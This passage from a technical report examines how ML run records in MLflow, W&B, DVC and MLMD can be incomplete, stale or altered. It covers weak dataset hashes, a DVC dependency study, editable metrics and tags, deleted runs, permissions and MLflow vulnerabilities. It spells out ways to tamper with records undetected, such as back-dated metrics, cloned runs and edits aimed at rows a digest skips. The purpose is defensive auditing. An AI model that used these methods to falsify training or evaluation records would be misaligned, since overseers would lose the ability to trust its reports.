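MLflow 3.3.1 also had a bug in how it hashed tables of test conversations, which often store each conversation in one cell as a list of messages. The function for these cells computed a hash and returned it, but a `finally` clause then returned an empty value, which in Python replaces the earlier one. MLflow therefore treated every list, dictionary or array in the table as empty. Two tables containing only conversations would normally get the same hash if they had the same number of rows and the same column names, even if every message differed.

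MLflow's current code fixes the bug and uses an empty value only for data types it can't process. It still samples ten rows. The same conversations can therefore have different hashes in old and new records, so anyone comparing them needs to know which release computed each hash.

MLflow does not present this hash as a security measure, and its code calls MD5 with the option `usedforsecurity=False`. The code first hashes the table's rows with a pandas function, using the default key 0123456789123456, which is printed in the public documentation. Anyone can therefore compute the hashes of altered tables and look for one that matches the original's.

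### W&B manifests and cloud storage

Each file in a W&B manifest has its own digest. When a script logs the artifact again, W&B computes new digests, compares them with those of the previous version and creates a new version if anything has changed. W&B will therefore detect an edit to any row of an uploaded data file.

For artifacts over 100 GB, W&B suggests referencing files in cloud storage instead of uploading them. If the files are in S3, Amazon's storage service, the manifest can identify each one by its ETag, a short string that S3 assigns to every stored object. The ETag of a small file uploaded in one piece can be the file's MD5 digest, depending on the encryption, but many people assume this of every ETag.

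Larger files are usually uploaded in parts, and AWS's *Checking object integrity for data uploads in Amazon S3* describes how S3 computes their ETags. S3 computes the MD5 digest of each part, joins these digests end to end, computes the MD5 digest of the result, and adds a dash and the number of parts. If the example team uploads its 14 gigabytes of weights in 140 parts of 100 megabytes, S3 joins 140 digests of 16 bytes each, and the ETag is the MD5 digest of those 2,240 bytes, followed by "-140". The same weights uploaded in parts of 200 megabytes would get a different ETag, ending in "-70".

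The MD5 digest of the downloaded weights will match neither ETag, so a recipient who computes it may wrongly suspect tampering. To check the file against an ETag, the recipient must know the size of the parts. AWS also warns that copying an object can change its checksum even though the data stay the same.

Despite these complications, ETags do detect real changes. In the W&B forum post *Digest mismatch error when trying to download model artifact from S3*, Ben described a training run during which an AWS service continuously copied checkpoints to S3. At the end of training, the script logged a W&B reference to the S3 folder. When Ben later tried to download the model, the download failed because one file's ETag no longer matched the manifest. Ben guessed that the script had logged the reference before the final model reached S3.

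W&B's support staff suggested turning on S3 versioning, which keeps the old version of a file when a new one replaces it, and Ben reported that this solved the problem. With versioning on, W&B's manifest entries include a version ID as well as the ETag, so W&B can retrieve the exact version it recorded. If Ben's guess was right, however, that version might be an earlier checkpoint rather than the final model, and the download would succeed without the error that had revealed the mix-up.

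W&B compared the ETags only because Ben downloaded the model through W&B. A script can declare an artifact as an input without downloading it, then read the files directly from S3. In that case, W&B records the link but doesn't check that the files still match the manifest.

A team can turn off checksums for a reference with `checksum=False`. W&B then records the parent folder's location but doesn't track the individual files. If the example team replaced all 250,000 rows in that folder, the entry would not change. The artifact version still has its own digest, so a recipient has to open the manifest to see whether that digest is based on any file digests.

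Some pipelines fingerprint their input files by combining their sizes and modification times, without reading the contents. TFX, TensorFlow's pipeline framework, probably does this for its input data, though that is worth confirming in the code of the release used. This method is fast even for huge datasets. But the fingerprint can change when the data hasn't, because copying a file often gives it a new modification time. It's also easy to change the data without changing the fingerprint, because anyone who can edit a file can usually set its modification time too.

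### Accidental and deliberate changes

Weak digests catch accidental changes more often than their gaps suggest, because such changes often affect many rows. Suppose a faulty script garbles 100 random rows out of 250,000. A digest of the first 10,000 rows covers 4% of the data, so it would miss all 100 about 1.7% of the time (0.96¹⁰⁰) and catch the fault about 98% of the time. MLflow's evaluation hash, which covers ten rows, would catch the same fault only about 0.4% of the time, though it would change if the script dropped a row.

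Someone who garbles 100 rows on purpose can choose rows that the digest doesn't cover, which reduces the chance of detection to zero. The table applies this reasoning to the main methods and four changes to the example's data.

| Method | Correcting row 180,000 | Adding 500 rows at the end | Shuffling the rows | Deliberately replacing 100 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLflow, Hugging Face data | Missed | Missed, but the row count changes | Caught | Missed |
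| MLflow, Polars data | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught, unless the attacker finds rows whose hashes have the same sum |
| MLflow, evaluation data | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| File sizes and modification times | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed if the attacker keeps the size and resets the time |
| W&B reference with ETags | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught, unless the attacker prepared both versions |
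| W&B reference without checksums | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| SHA-256 of every file | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |

ETags are an exception because of a weakness in MD5. Researchers have known since 2004 how to construct two different files with the same MD5 digest. Nobody has a practical way to create a file that matches the MD5 digest of someone else's file, so ETags offer reasonable protection against a stranger who alters an honest team's data, but less against a data supplier who may have prepared two versions with the same digest.

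All of this concerns changes made after an honest team has computed the digest. A dishonest team using MLflow could more easily train on one dataset and log the digest of another, and signing the record later would not correct the mismatch.

### A SHA-256 manifest

A team can fill most of these gaps with a manifest, a plain text file that lists the path, size and SHA-256 digest of every file that training used or produced. For the example run, the manifest would list each data file (shard), the base model's weight files, the checkpoints and the finished weights. It should also include the model's settings file and its tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes, because changing either can alter the model's behavior even if the weights stay the same.

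The order of the steps matters because a file can change after someone computes its digest but before the training code reads it.

1. Before training, copy the data and the base model to a folder that the training job can read but not change.
2. Compute the SHA-256 digest of every file in that folder and write the manifest, sorted by path so that the same files always produce the same manifest.
3. Compute the SHA-256 digest of the manifest itself. This one value now identifies all the inputs. Log it with the run and upload the manifest.
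4. After a crash, compute the digests again and stop if any of them differ.
5. When training ends, wait until every upload has finished, then write a second manifest for the outputs.

Waiting for the uploads avoids the mistake Ben suspected. In MLflow, the manifest's digest should go into a tag or parameter, because the recommended maximum for a dataset digest is ten characters.

Hashing everything is quick at this scale, so speed, the usual reason for hashing only a sample, isn't a strong one. A computer that hashes 500 megabytes a second needs 28 seconds for 14 gigabytes of weights. If each of the 250,000 rows takes up 2 kilobytes, the data add one second. A petabyte would take a single process 23 days, but shards can be hashed independently, so 1,000 processes could finish in about 33 minutes.

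Teams that upload files to S3 in parts have to compute the SHA-256 digest of each whole file themselves. According to AWS, the SHA-256 value that S3 can store for such a file is built from the digests of its parts. The only whole-file checksums S3 offers for these uploads are CRCs, which catch transmission errors but are easy for an attacker to forge. A sample program from AWS computes the SHA-256 digest of the whole file as it uploads the parts, then saves it as a tag on the stored object.

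A SHA-256 manifest identifies a file's bytes, which can change even when the content does not. Saving the same 250,000 rows in another file format changes every digest. If the team converts its data, it should keep the conversion script and the manifests from before and after, so that a recipient can repeat the conversion and compare the results.

The manifest also can't reveal which rows the uncommitted filter dropped, so the recipient needs the exact code as well.

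### Fixed versions and committed code

Names that can be reassigned cause problems even when the data they refer to are sound. In W&B, `latest` refers to the most recent version of an artifact, whereas `v3` always refers to the same version. Suppose the example script requests `latest`, which is `v3` when training starts. During the outage after the crash, a colleague logs a corrected dataset as `v4`. The restarted script then trains on `v4`, so the final weights come from training on both versions, even though the code has not changed.

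A training script should request a fixed version, such as `v3`, a numbered version of a Delta table or a particular S3 version ID. MLflow's logging function accepts a revision for a Hugging Face dataset but does not require one. Without it, the recorded source may contain only the dataset's name, and anyone who loads the dataset later will get whatever its publisher offers at the time. The same applies to a base model downloaded by name. A version number also depends on the service that assigned it, so the record should include the SHA-256 digest as well.

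The simplest rule for code is to refuse to start a run from a folder with uncommitted changes. Before training, the launch script can call `git status --porcelain` and stop if the command prints anything. This normally catches new files as well as edits to existing ones, but not files that Git is set to ignore. The script should also check that the commit exists in the shared repository, because other people can't retrieve it from an engineer's laptop.

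Engineers who try ten small changes in an afternoon may resent committing each one by hand. The launch script can instead commit the folder's contents to a scratch branch and log that commit's identifier. In the example, this would have saved the filter that drops long rows in its own commit before the first training step.

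## How complete and accurate run records are in practice

Even an honest and careful team can leave an input out of its record. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from projects that use Data Version Control (DVC), an open-source tool that adds datasets and pipeline steps to a Git repository.

### Missing dependencies in 714 DVC pipelines

A DVC project lists its steps, called stages, in `dvc.yaml`. Each entry gives the stage's command, the files it depends on, the parameters it reads and the files it produces. After running a stage, DVC writes the parameter values and an MD5 digest of each listed file to `dvc.lock`. Running `dvc repro` compares the current files with these digests and reruns only the stages where something has changed. A team that commits both files to Git therefore has a record of which inputs produced which outputs, even without a tracker.

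The digests cover only the files that someone listed. Suppose the example team's training stage lists `train.py`, the 250,000 rows and the base model, but not `filters.py`, which `train.py` imports to filter long rows. An engineer lowers the filter's limit from 2,000 words to 1,000 and commits the change. DVC finds that every listed file still matches its digest, so it keeps the old weights. Every line of `dvc.lock` is correct, but anyone who checks out that commit gets a filter with a 1,000-word limit and weights trained with the 2,000-word limit.

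Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, looked for this situation in public repositories. They started with 3,524 candidates and kept 714 pipelines with at least two stages and ten usable commits. The median pipeline had 4 stages and 23 commits, and there were 38,083 commits in total. For each commit, a program worked out which stages DVC would rerun. It also read the code to find the Python modules each stage imports and the configuration files it names. If one of these had changed but DVC would have kept the stage's old result, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla counted the commit as stale reuse. They ignored changes to comments and formatting.

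Incomplete declarations were common. In the latest version of each repository, 54% of the stages that run a Python script left out at least one local code file they use, and 66% of pipelines had such a stage. About 6% of stages didn't list the script they run. Most of these omissions did no harm, because the missing file rarely changed unless a listed file changed too. Stale reuse occurred in 3.3% of commits, affecting 218 pipelines (31%).

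Mukhopadhyay and Nalla then examined 40 random cases by hand and confirmed a missing dependency in 36. In 14 of the 40, the change had plausibly altered the stage's output. One rewrote the instructions given to AI agents under test, and another changed how the learning rate rises at the start of training. If the sample is representative, about 1.2% of all commits kept a result that the current code would probably not reproduce. Stale results were most common in evaluation stages, where 4.9% of the results DVC would have reused were stale, compared with 2.8% in training stages.

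The Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois publishes the DVC pipeline behind its estimates of home values. Until August 2024, the pipeline's stages didn't list the scripts they ran, so DVC could reuse old results after a script changed. In January 2024, someone corrected a line in the script that measures how uniform and fair the assessments are. The line had been cutting estimates down to 1 when it should have been raising very low ones to 1, but DVC would have kept the old results after the fix. The replay found stale reuse in 83 of the 264 commits before the maintainers listed the scripts, and in none of the 141 commits afterwards.

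The table compares rules for deciding which stages to rerun after a commit. It shows that automatically listing every imported module removes most of the problem with little downside.

| Rule | Share of stage executions needed | Commits with stale reuse | Commits with stale reuse, counting changes to the software environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVC's own rule | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Also count every imported module as a dependency | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
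| Also count package lists and other environment files | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| DVC's rule, but rerun everything if a file that no stage lists has changed | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The last column is an upper estimate, because it treats every change to a package list as if it affected every Python stage.

Checking signatures and digests doesn't catch stale reuse. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built a release check that verifies both, and it accepted all 1,237 commits with stale reuse because every declared digest matched.

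The replay tested the declarations in `dvc.yaml`, not the digests in `dvc.lock`, so it doesn't measure how often lock files are missing or incorrect. It also imitated DVC's rule without running DVC, and could not detect whether an engineer had forced a stage to rerun. The analysis misses files whose paths the code builds at runtime, so the true rate of omission is probably higher.

### Repeating results from saved records

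Mukhopadhyay and Nalla also tried to rerun 40 stale cases. They chose stages that needed no outside data, network connection or GPU-only software, which should have made them easier to rerun. They planned to run each stage twice on the old code, to check that its output was stable, and once on the new code. Only three cases completed all three runs and gave the same output both times on the old code. The new code changed the output in one of those three. In four more cases, the old code gave two different outputs. One stage ran on the old code but failed on the new. The other 32 failed for reasons that included missing files, undeclared packages and errors in the code. Three cases are far too few to estimate how often stale results are wrong, but the failures show how hard it can be to rerun even a small public project from its repository alone.

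In a small survey of researchers reported in *A Framework for Supporting the Reproducibility of Computational Experiments* (2025), 79% cited missing information as a barrier to repeating computational work, 63% cited unavailable data, and 63% cited inaccessible code.

Sometimes only the original team knows the missing information. *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) describes an earlier attempt by a researcher named Raff to reimplement 255 machine-learning papers without looking at the official code. Raff succeeded with 63.5% of them overall, and with 85% when the original authors helped. Those figures are for papers, not run records, but they suggest how much a recipient loses when nobody from the original team can answer questions.

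*What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) gives an unusually candid account of an incomplete record, based on the research team's audit of its own archive at the end of the project. The team could recover the main choices behind the experiments, but for some groups of runs it no longer had the exact learning rates, batch sizes, training-length limits or early-stopping rules. For the central results table, it had kept the averages but not the value for each random seed, so it could not report how much the results varied and made no claim of statistical significance. The team had also used GPT-4 to translate text but recorded only the model's family name, not the exact version. Anyone who repeats the translations may get slightly different text and won't be able to tell from the archive which differences come from the model.

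Preprocessing, the cleaning and conversion of data before training, is another weak point. Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026) write in *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* that MLflow, DVC, W&B, Neptune and a similar tracker called Comet can record dataset versions, model versions and settings, but aren't built to record preprocessing steps or the choice of columns, or features, a model uses. They instead used yProv4ML, a Python library that stores records in PROV-O, a standard provenance vocabulary for describing activities, the things they use or produce, and the people or programs responsible.

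Vonderhaar and colleagues tested the approach on two small examples. In one, a program fitted a straight line to a public dataset. The saved record included the data, the preprocessing steps and the resulting formula. They followed that record in Microsoft Excel, removing the empty entries, rescaling the input variable and fitting the line, and obtained the same formula.

This example does repeat a result from saved provenance, but a very easy one, because ordinary line fitting has a single best answer. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model, by contrast, depend on the random seed, the order of the rows and the hardware. Vonderhaar and colleagues also did not test the five trackers against yProv4ML. A programmer can record preprocessing in a tracker too, by storing the script in W&B as an artifact or describing each step in an MLflow tag. In practice, yProv4ML's users set out to record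 these steps, while a tracker's users have to think of doing so. In both cases, the entries depend on what the developer's calls report.

Alnasir (2026) writes in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* that file-based pipelines may also fail to specify tokenizers, feature definitions, random seeds and small differences in arithmetic between types of hardware. The example team could store digests of every file and still not record the random seeds or the arithmetic differences.

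A run record can also link a correct result to the wrong checkpoint or dataset. *RECLAIM* (2026), a study of whether AI agents can repeat published results, has a failure category for agents that measure the wrong checkpoint, dataset or part of a dataset. If the example team records only "validation loss 1.9", a person could likewise measure the wrong one of its six checkpoints. *ReproBridge* (2026), which tests agents on 1,029 tasks from 36 papers, uses an automated auditor to trace each submitted value back to an output file, an execution record and the script that produced it. Engineers can trace any number they plan to publish from a run record in the same way.

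### Logging calls in public code

Studies of public code help explain why run records lack so many details. *Studying Logging Practice in Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Khomh and Li, 2023) found about 21,000 logging calls in 110 GitHub projects, 24 of which had none. Calls to general-purpose libraries, which mostly write lines of text, outnumbered calls to machine-learning tools such as MLflow and W&B by 11 to 1. In a sample classified by hand, 36% of the calls were in training code, 14% in data-loading code and 6% in model-evaluation code.

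Many facts about a run may exist only as text in the console output. A line such as "finished loading data" could help someone reading that output, but nobody can search a tracker by it or trace it to a file.

A later study, *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025), classified 340 such calls by what they recorded. The calls came from 85 projects that showed some concern for privacy, fairness or similar principles. Of these calls, 48 recorded training settings, 17 recorded performance and 15 recorded model weights. Another 249 recorded general information such as debugging messages, and the researchers couldn't classify the remaining 11. They had no category for which training data was used, so any call that recorded this would probably have counted as general information.

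These proportions don't measure how complete the records are, because both studies examined source code rather than run records. A single call inside a training loop can store 3,000 loss values, and one call to MLflow's automatic logging can store dozens of settings. *Empirical Characterization of Logging Smells in Machine Learning Code* (2026), a later paper from the same group, presents a plan to catalog poor logging habits in 444 repositories. The planned study will test whether projects that mix general-purpose and specialized tools end up with redundant or inconsistent records, but it has no results yet.

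Direct evidence about users is also limited. *Machine learning experiment management tools* reports a survey of 81 practitioners, 70% of whom used specialized tools for their experiments. That figure doesn't show what they log with these tools or how often they check them.

### Google's production pipelines

*Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Xin, Miao and colleagues, 2021) analyzed a much larger set of records, kept at Google. These MLMD records covered 3,000 pipelines that had trained more than 450,000 models over four months. The pipelines used TFX, which writes entries to MLMD automatically. The records contained 7.7 million executions and 20 million artifacts, and a single pipeline could have more than 6,900 entries.

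Xin and colleagues divided this history into one piece per training run, containing the steps that fed the run, any checks on its data, and the later steps that tested or deployed the model. They found that about 80% of the trained models were never deployed. The training code was unchanged between consecutive runs 84.5% of the time, and consecutive runs shared about two-thirds of their input data on average. Loss curves don't contain this information, and surveying hundreds of teams would have been slow and unreliable.

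The store was less useful for explaining why things happened. Xin and colleagues considered several explanations for the undeployed models, including changes in the code, changes in the data and limits on how often a pipeline could deploy. None accounted for the pattern. The researchers also lacked the information to say for certain which of these models were wasted, because a later training run might have started from one of them.

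The records available to Xin and colleagues also lacked the data themselves and held only summary statistics, such as the average of a column. Xin and colleagues had to estimate from these how similar two datasets were. Google's teams may have had good privacy reasons for keeping the data elsewhere, but an investigator with the same records could not check whether a training set contained a particular document.

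The study covered only pipelines that had deployed at least one model, so it provides little information about projects that failed completely. It is good evidence of how much a store can hold when a pipeline fills it automatically. But it did not check the entries against another source, so it is weak evidence of how accurate they are.

### From small projects to large laboratories

The error rates for missing dependencies come mostly from small public projects, many of them probably coursework or personal experiments. Only 22 of the 714 DVC pipelines had five or more GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity. Stale reuse affected 3.0% of commits in those 22 pipelines, close to the overall rate, but the uncertainty range is 0.6% to 10.3%, so the rate in more popular projects might be much lower or much higher.

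Large laboratories have the advantage that software like Google's records many steps without relying on each programmer, and a company can require every team to use it. But large training runs also have more interruptions to record. If each machine has a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day, the chance of at least one failure that day is 0.4% for a run on four machines and 63% for a run on 1,000. None of these studies measured how well the developers of the largest models record their restarts and repairs, so the percentages from DVC shouldn't be applied to those developers. The underlying fault, a digest that covers only declared files, can still occur in a project of any size.

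### Finding gaps in the example record

A basic check is whether every expected field has a value. *Twelve quick tips for designing AI-driven HPC workflows* (2026), a guide for users of high-performance computers, recommends much the same fields as Tan and colleagues, plus metrics and the identifier of the container image. A container image is the packaged software environment in which the code runs.

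A record can pass this check and still describe the run inaccurately. The following gaps can all occur in the example even when every field is filled in.

Settings can change after the script logs them. Suppose the script logs a batch size of 256 rows, eight for each of the 32 GPUs. The GPUs run out of memory, and a training library automatically halves the batch size. The logged batch size implies that 3,000 steps used 768,000 rows, counting repeats, but they used 384,000. The logged value looks normal, but an engineer can find the error if the data loader (the code that reads rows and passes them to the model) keeps its own count. The engineer compares that count with the logged batch size multiplied by the number of steps. For the learning rate, the script should log the value the optimizer uses at each step, not just the value in the settings file.

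Filtering inside the loader is harder to detect from the run record. Suppose the uncommitted filter drops 15,000 of the 250,000 rows and the batch size stays at 256. One pass through the data then takes 918 steps instead of 977, so in a run without a crash, the third pass ends at step 2,754 instead of 2,931. A reader could notice this if the script logged the number of each pass, but few people would think to do the calculation. A better check is to log how many rows enter and leave the loader, along with a digest of the identifiers of the rows that leave. If the two counts differ, the committed code should account for the difference.

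The crash splits the history in two. If only the second part reaches a recipient, its first step number is 1,501 and its loss starts unusually low. If the script restarted its numbering at 1, only the low loss remains as a clue. Two checks find the gap:

1. Put the step ranges of all the linked runs together and confirm that they cover every step from 1 to 3,000.
2. Trace the starting weights of each run either to an output of another recorded run or to a declared base model.

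Such splits can also happen without a fault. *MLXP* points out that a cluster's scheduler may stop a low-priority job to free its machines and restart it later. MLXP stores each run's status, so researchers can separate incomplete runs from finished ones before comparing results.

Even a correct link between the two runs doesn't show what the restart restored. Alnasir notes that some scientific workflows can recover properly only from a consistent snapshot that includes the weights, the optimizer state and the history of which data the program selected. The example crash came partway through a pass over the data. If the checkpoint held only weights, the loader would probably begin a new pass, and the model would see some rows more often than others. A jump in the loss or learning rate just after step 1,500 can be a sign of a weights-only restart. The most direct check is to list what the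 checkpoint contains and compare the row identifiers on either side of the restart.

Engineers also intervene by hand. If the loss rises sharply at step 2,200, someone might pause the job for 40 minutes, halve the learning rate and continue. The record will show an unusually long interval between two steps and, if the script logs the learning rate throughout, a drop that the planned schedule doesn't explain. A program can find both by recalculating the schedule from the logged settings and flagging any step that took much longer than its neighbors, but the engineer still has to write down the reason for the change.

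Researchers can intervene in a run without changing any setting. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe researchers who check results on the test data during training and stop when those results are favorable. The run record would show an ordinary run that ended early. A team can make this easier to spot by logging the planned number of steps and the stopping rule before training begins, then comparing them with how the run actually ended.

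Unlogged failures are the hardest gap to see from inside a tracker. A job that crashes before it calls `start_run` leaves no entry, and neither does one launched with tracking turned off. Finding these jobs requires another source, such as the scheduler's list of the jobs it started. Each training job on that list should match at least one run in the tracker. If the scheduler lists 43 training jobs and the tracker has runs for only 40 of them, the team needs to find out why three are missing.

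A system that assigns identifiers before each attempt can avoid most of this work. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) describes 1,445 trials in which a language model proposed changes to machine-learning experiments. Every trial, including the failures, had a complete chain of identifiers linking the proposal, code change, run, metric and final decision. Some failed trials had no saved code change because they stopped before the work began, and others had no metric because they crashed while running. A missing file is much easier to interpret when the record shows where the attempt stopped. However, having complete identifiers does not show that the values attached to them were correct.

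Even when a tracker holds every run, the copy given to someone else can be incomplete. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that authors decide which runs to share as well as what to log. An export of only the best run leaves out the other attempts, as does an attestation. To find them, the recipient needs the full list of runs in the project and, ideally, the scheduler's list of jobs.

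## How run records are changed, deleted or lost

Suppose the example team's record is complete and correct when training ends, with a final validation loss of 1.9. A recipient opens it a year later and sees 1.6. This could happen without a break-in, because trackers let users correct, relabel and delete runs, which helps a team tidy up its own work. Whether the recipient can rely on the number depends on who could write to the record during that year and whether an edit would have left a trace.

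### Editing a finished run in MLflow

Programs use an MLflow server through a common set of calls. The reference for these calls, MLflow's *REST API*, gives different rules for different kinds of entry.

| Entry | Later changes | What remains of the old value |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | None; MLflow rejects a different value | The original |
| Metrics | Users can add values but not overwrite them | Every value, in the metric's history |
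| Tags | Users can overwrite or delete them, even after the run ends | Nothing |
| Run name, status and end time | Users can replace them | Nothing |
| Start time | The caller chooses it when creating the run; the update call has no field for it | The original |
| Files | Users can add more; an upload to the same path probably replaces the earlier file | Whatever the storage service keeps |

Parameters are the best protected, so the digest of the team's SHA-256 manifest should be stored in a parameter rather than a tag. The digest is 64 characters long, which is within MLflow's limits.

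The Git commit and the user's name have much less protection because they are tags. Someone with edit access could replace the commit identifier with a later one, and the run would show no sign of the change. A script can guard against this by also logging the commit as a parameter.

Nobody can overwrite a metric, but adding a value can change what most readers see. When MLflow returns a run, it includes only the latest value of each metric by timestamp, or the highest value if several share that timestamp. If a colleague logs a validation loss of 1.6 at step 3,000 in March, MLflow will return 1.6 from then on. The 1.9 stays in the full history, so a reader who checks there will find two values for step 3,000. The crash doesn't explain this duplicate, because it accounts only for those at steps 1,501 to 1,700.

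Whoever logs a metric also supplies its timestamp. Someone who later logs a new value for an existing metric could date it one millisecond after the old one, so that both appear to come from the day of training. Adding a metric that the run never had leaves even less evidence, because there is no earlier value to compare it with. A benchmark score added later with a timestamp from the original run looks like any other result.

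A user can get around the rule on parameters by creating a second run with the same name, start time and metric timestamps, logging a different learning rate in it, and deleting the first run. The copy has a new run ID but otherwise looks like the original. A recipient could detect the swap if another system, such as the cluster's scheduler, had stored the original ID.

Weights need separate protection because they are stored in a service with its own permissions. MLflow's record of a model has no digest, so if someone replaced the finished weights with others of the same name, the change could not be detected from the record.

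### Editing records in W&B and MLMD

W&B protects some entries more firmly. Nobody can change an artifact version's manifest after a script has logged it, and `run.log` can't rewrite an earlier step of the history.

The summary, which normally holds one final value per metric, and the settings in `config` are easier to change. W&B's Python library has long let a script load a finished run, assign new values to either, and save them. Someone could change the summary's validation loss to 1.6 while the loss curve still ends at 1.9. A recipient should read final results from the curve, or at least check that the summary matches it.

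These rules can vary between releases and between W&B's hosted and private versions. The example team can test its own installation in a few minutes by creating a throwaway run, editing every field it can, and checking whether W&B still shows the old values anywhere.

MLMD uses the same call to add an entry and to update one. In TensorFlow's example, the developer changes the execution's state to "COMPLETED" by submitting the execution again with its existing ID. A user could change a dataset's location or a custom digest property in the same way. MLMD would keep the new value and the time of the last update, but not the old value. If the dataset's record was last updated months after training, the recipient should ask what changed.

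The events that link artifacts to executions are probably harder to alter, because MLMD's usual call for recording events only adds new ones. A user could still add a false event, such as one listing a licensed dataset as an input when the training run never read it.

### Deleted runs

Deleting a run in MLflow only marks it as deleted, and a user with the right permission can restore it. Searches leave out deleted runs unless the caller asks for them. If the example team made 40 attempts and deleted 37, an ordinary search would return three runs, and a search that included deleted runs would return all 40. Anyone checking how selectively a team has reported its results should ask for the full list.

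Permanently deleting a run requires a further command, `mlflow gc`, which removes the run's parameters, metrics, tags and files. According to MLflow's *Command-Line Interface*, the command doesn't check whether someone has pinned the run in the web interface, tagged it as important or registered its model for use. If a colleague deletes the run behind a model that customers are using, the next `mlflow gc` can erase that model's history.

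Cleanup can also remove too much or too little. MLflow's cleanup command has an option that is documented as limiting it to particular runs, but claudia's blog post *Mlflow Deletion Explained* reports that the command also removed every other run marked as deleted. The post also describes a cleanup that erased the database entries but left the files because the storage settings were wrong. Weights without a run record reveal little about how the model was trained, so it is safer to test the command on a copy of the database first.

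Older MLflow installations that keep metadata as plain files move deleted experiments to a `.trash` folder, and MLflow recommends a scheduled job to empty it. On the hosted version, Databricks' *Delete Runs* describes a call that bulk-deletes an experiment's runs created before a chosen time. Both are reasonable ways to save space, but either can remove the failed attempts that put the successful run in context.

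### Who can write to the record

The person who makes an edit largely determines what evidence of it survives.

| Writer | What they can change | What trace remains |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Anything its account may edit, often including earlier runs | Old metric values; little else |
| Colleague with project access | The same, and perhaps deletion | Deleted runs, until someone purges them |
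| Administrator with database access | Every entry, including parameters and old metric values | None in the tracker; perhaps database logs and backups |
| Hosting company | Every customer's records, or the whole service | Copies that customers exported |
| Intruder | Whatever the stolen account or server can reach | Perhaps server logs, unless the intruder can edit those too |
| AI agent | Whatever its account may edit | The same as for training code |

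Administrator access to the database matters most for small teams. Anyone who can write to MLflow's default database file, `mlflow.db`, can change a recorded learning rate with an ordinary database program, because MLflow's rule against overwriting parameters applies only to changes made through MLflow.

### Logins, roles and audit logs

An MLflow server doesn't require a login unless the team turns on authentication. Without logins, anyone who can reach the server over the network can make all the edits described so far. MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password* describes how to enable them. Once logins are on, every user can read everything by default but needs further permission to change anything. A user with EDIT permission can log metrics and set tags, but deleting or restoring a run requires MANAGE.

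In MLflow, an experiment is a named group of runs, and whoever creates one automatically gets MANAGE permission on it. Many training scripts create their own experiments, so the account that logs the results can often delete them too. A team can avoid this by having an administrator create the experiment and give the training account only EDIT permission.

MLflow's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)* explains that, before version 3.17, access to an experiment meant access to everything inside it. An administrator can now let a user edit an experiment but only read its runs, or the reverse. There is also a DENY setting, which overrides other permissions.

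MLflow doesn't accept a permission for a single run ID, so a permission on runs covers all runs in every experiment the user can read. By default, users can read every experiment. If the example team gives its training account EDIT on runs, that account can probably edit every run on the server. It is safer to give the account EDIT on the one experiment it needs.

MLflow cannot limit an account to the run it is currently logging. For an important model, the team can use a separate experiment and reduce the training account to READ permission on that experiment when training ends. Administrators can still edit the run because no setting restricts them.

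MLflow's guide to logins lists the permission required for each call but describes no audit log, a lasting record of who changed what and when. A team can partly make up for this by placing a proxy in front of the server and logging every request that changes data. Ordinary web logs are much less useful because they usually contain the time and address of a request but not its contents. W&B has offered audit logs to business customers, so a team that uses it should check whether its plan includes them, how long entries are kept, and whether they cover edits to `config` and the summary.

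### Security flaws in MLflow

In 2026, several public reports described cases where the MLflow server did not enforce permissions. The consequences range from false entries to full control of the server.

The simplest flaw was that every copy of MLflow had the same default administrator password. According to Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Use of Default Password Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026), a researcher reported it in October 2025 and the organization made it public in February 2026. An update in October 2026 lists version 3.16.1 as the fix. OSV's *CVE-2026-2635* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates the flaw's severity at 7.3 out of 10 but lists only version 3.4.0 as affected. A security scanner that relies on that list might miss the flaw in a server running version 3.10. Even after an upgrade, an existing administrator account probably keeps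 the default password until someone changes it, because MLflow sets that password only when it first creates the account.

Another flaw affected servers whose owners had turned logins on. OSV's *CVE-2026-2652* (2026) explains that, in version 3.9.0 and earlier, some parts of the server didn't check for a login in a common configuration. Outsiders could start or cancel jobs and add false traces, which are records of an application's calls to a model, but the flaw didn't let them edit training parameters directly. A related flaw in the same job system was potentially worse. According to *CVE-2026-0545* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, it could let outsiders run their own code on servers with certain job settings, and that code could alter any record the server can write to.

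MLflow fixed the missing login checks in version 3.10.0, released in February 2026, but the public vulnerability entry didn't appear until May. CrowdSec's *MLflow Authentication Bypass (CVE-2026-2652)* reports 352 attack signals from 129 addresses over 17 days, starting on July 20. CrowdSec, which sells protection against such attacks, linked 79% of the attempts to taking over servers and 5% to stealing data. The attackers apparently wanted computers rather than experiment records, but a team can't assume its records are intact after an intruder has controlled its tracking server.

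Other flaws let legitimate users exceed their permissions. *CVE-2025-15381 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes one that let any logged-in user read traces and add assessments to them, even in experiments the user had no permission to see. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2657* (2026) rates it 8.1.

Releasebot's *MLflow Release Notes* lists a fix in MLflow 3.18.0, from November 2026, that makes the server use the same run ID for a file upload as for the permission check before it. Earlier versions may therefore have checked a user's access to one run and then added the file to another. The release also fixes a flaw in how MLflow handled file paths for traces.

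Opening someone else's model carries a different risk, because a malicious model file may be able to run commands on the computer that loads it. MLflow 3.8.1 fixed one such flaw, and version 3.18.0 added a setting that blocks code supplied with a model from running. Anyone who downloads a model to check it against its record should turn that setting on and use an isolated machine.

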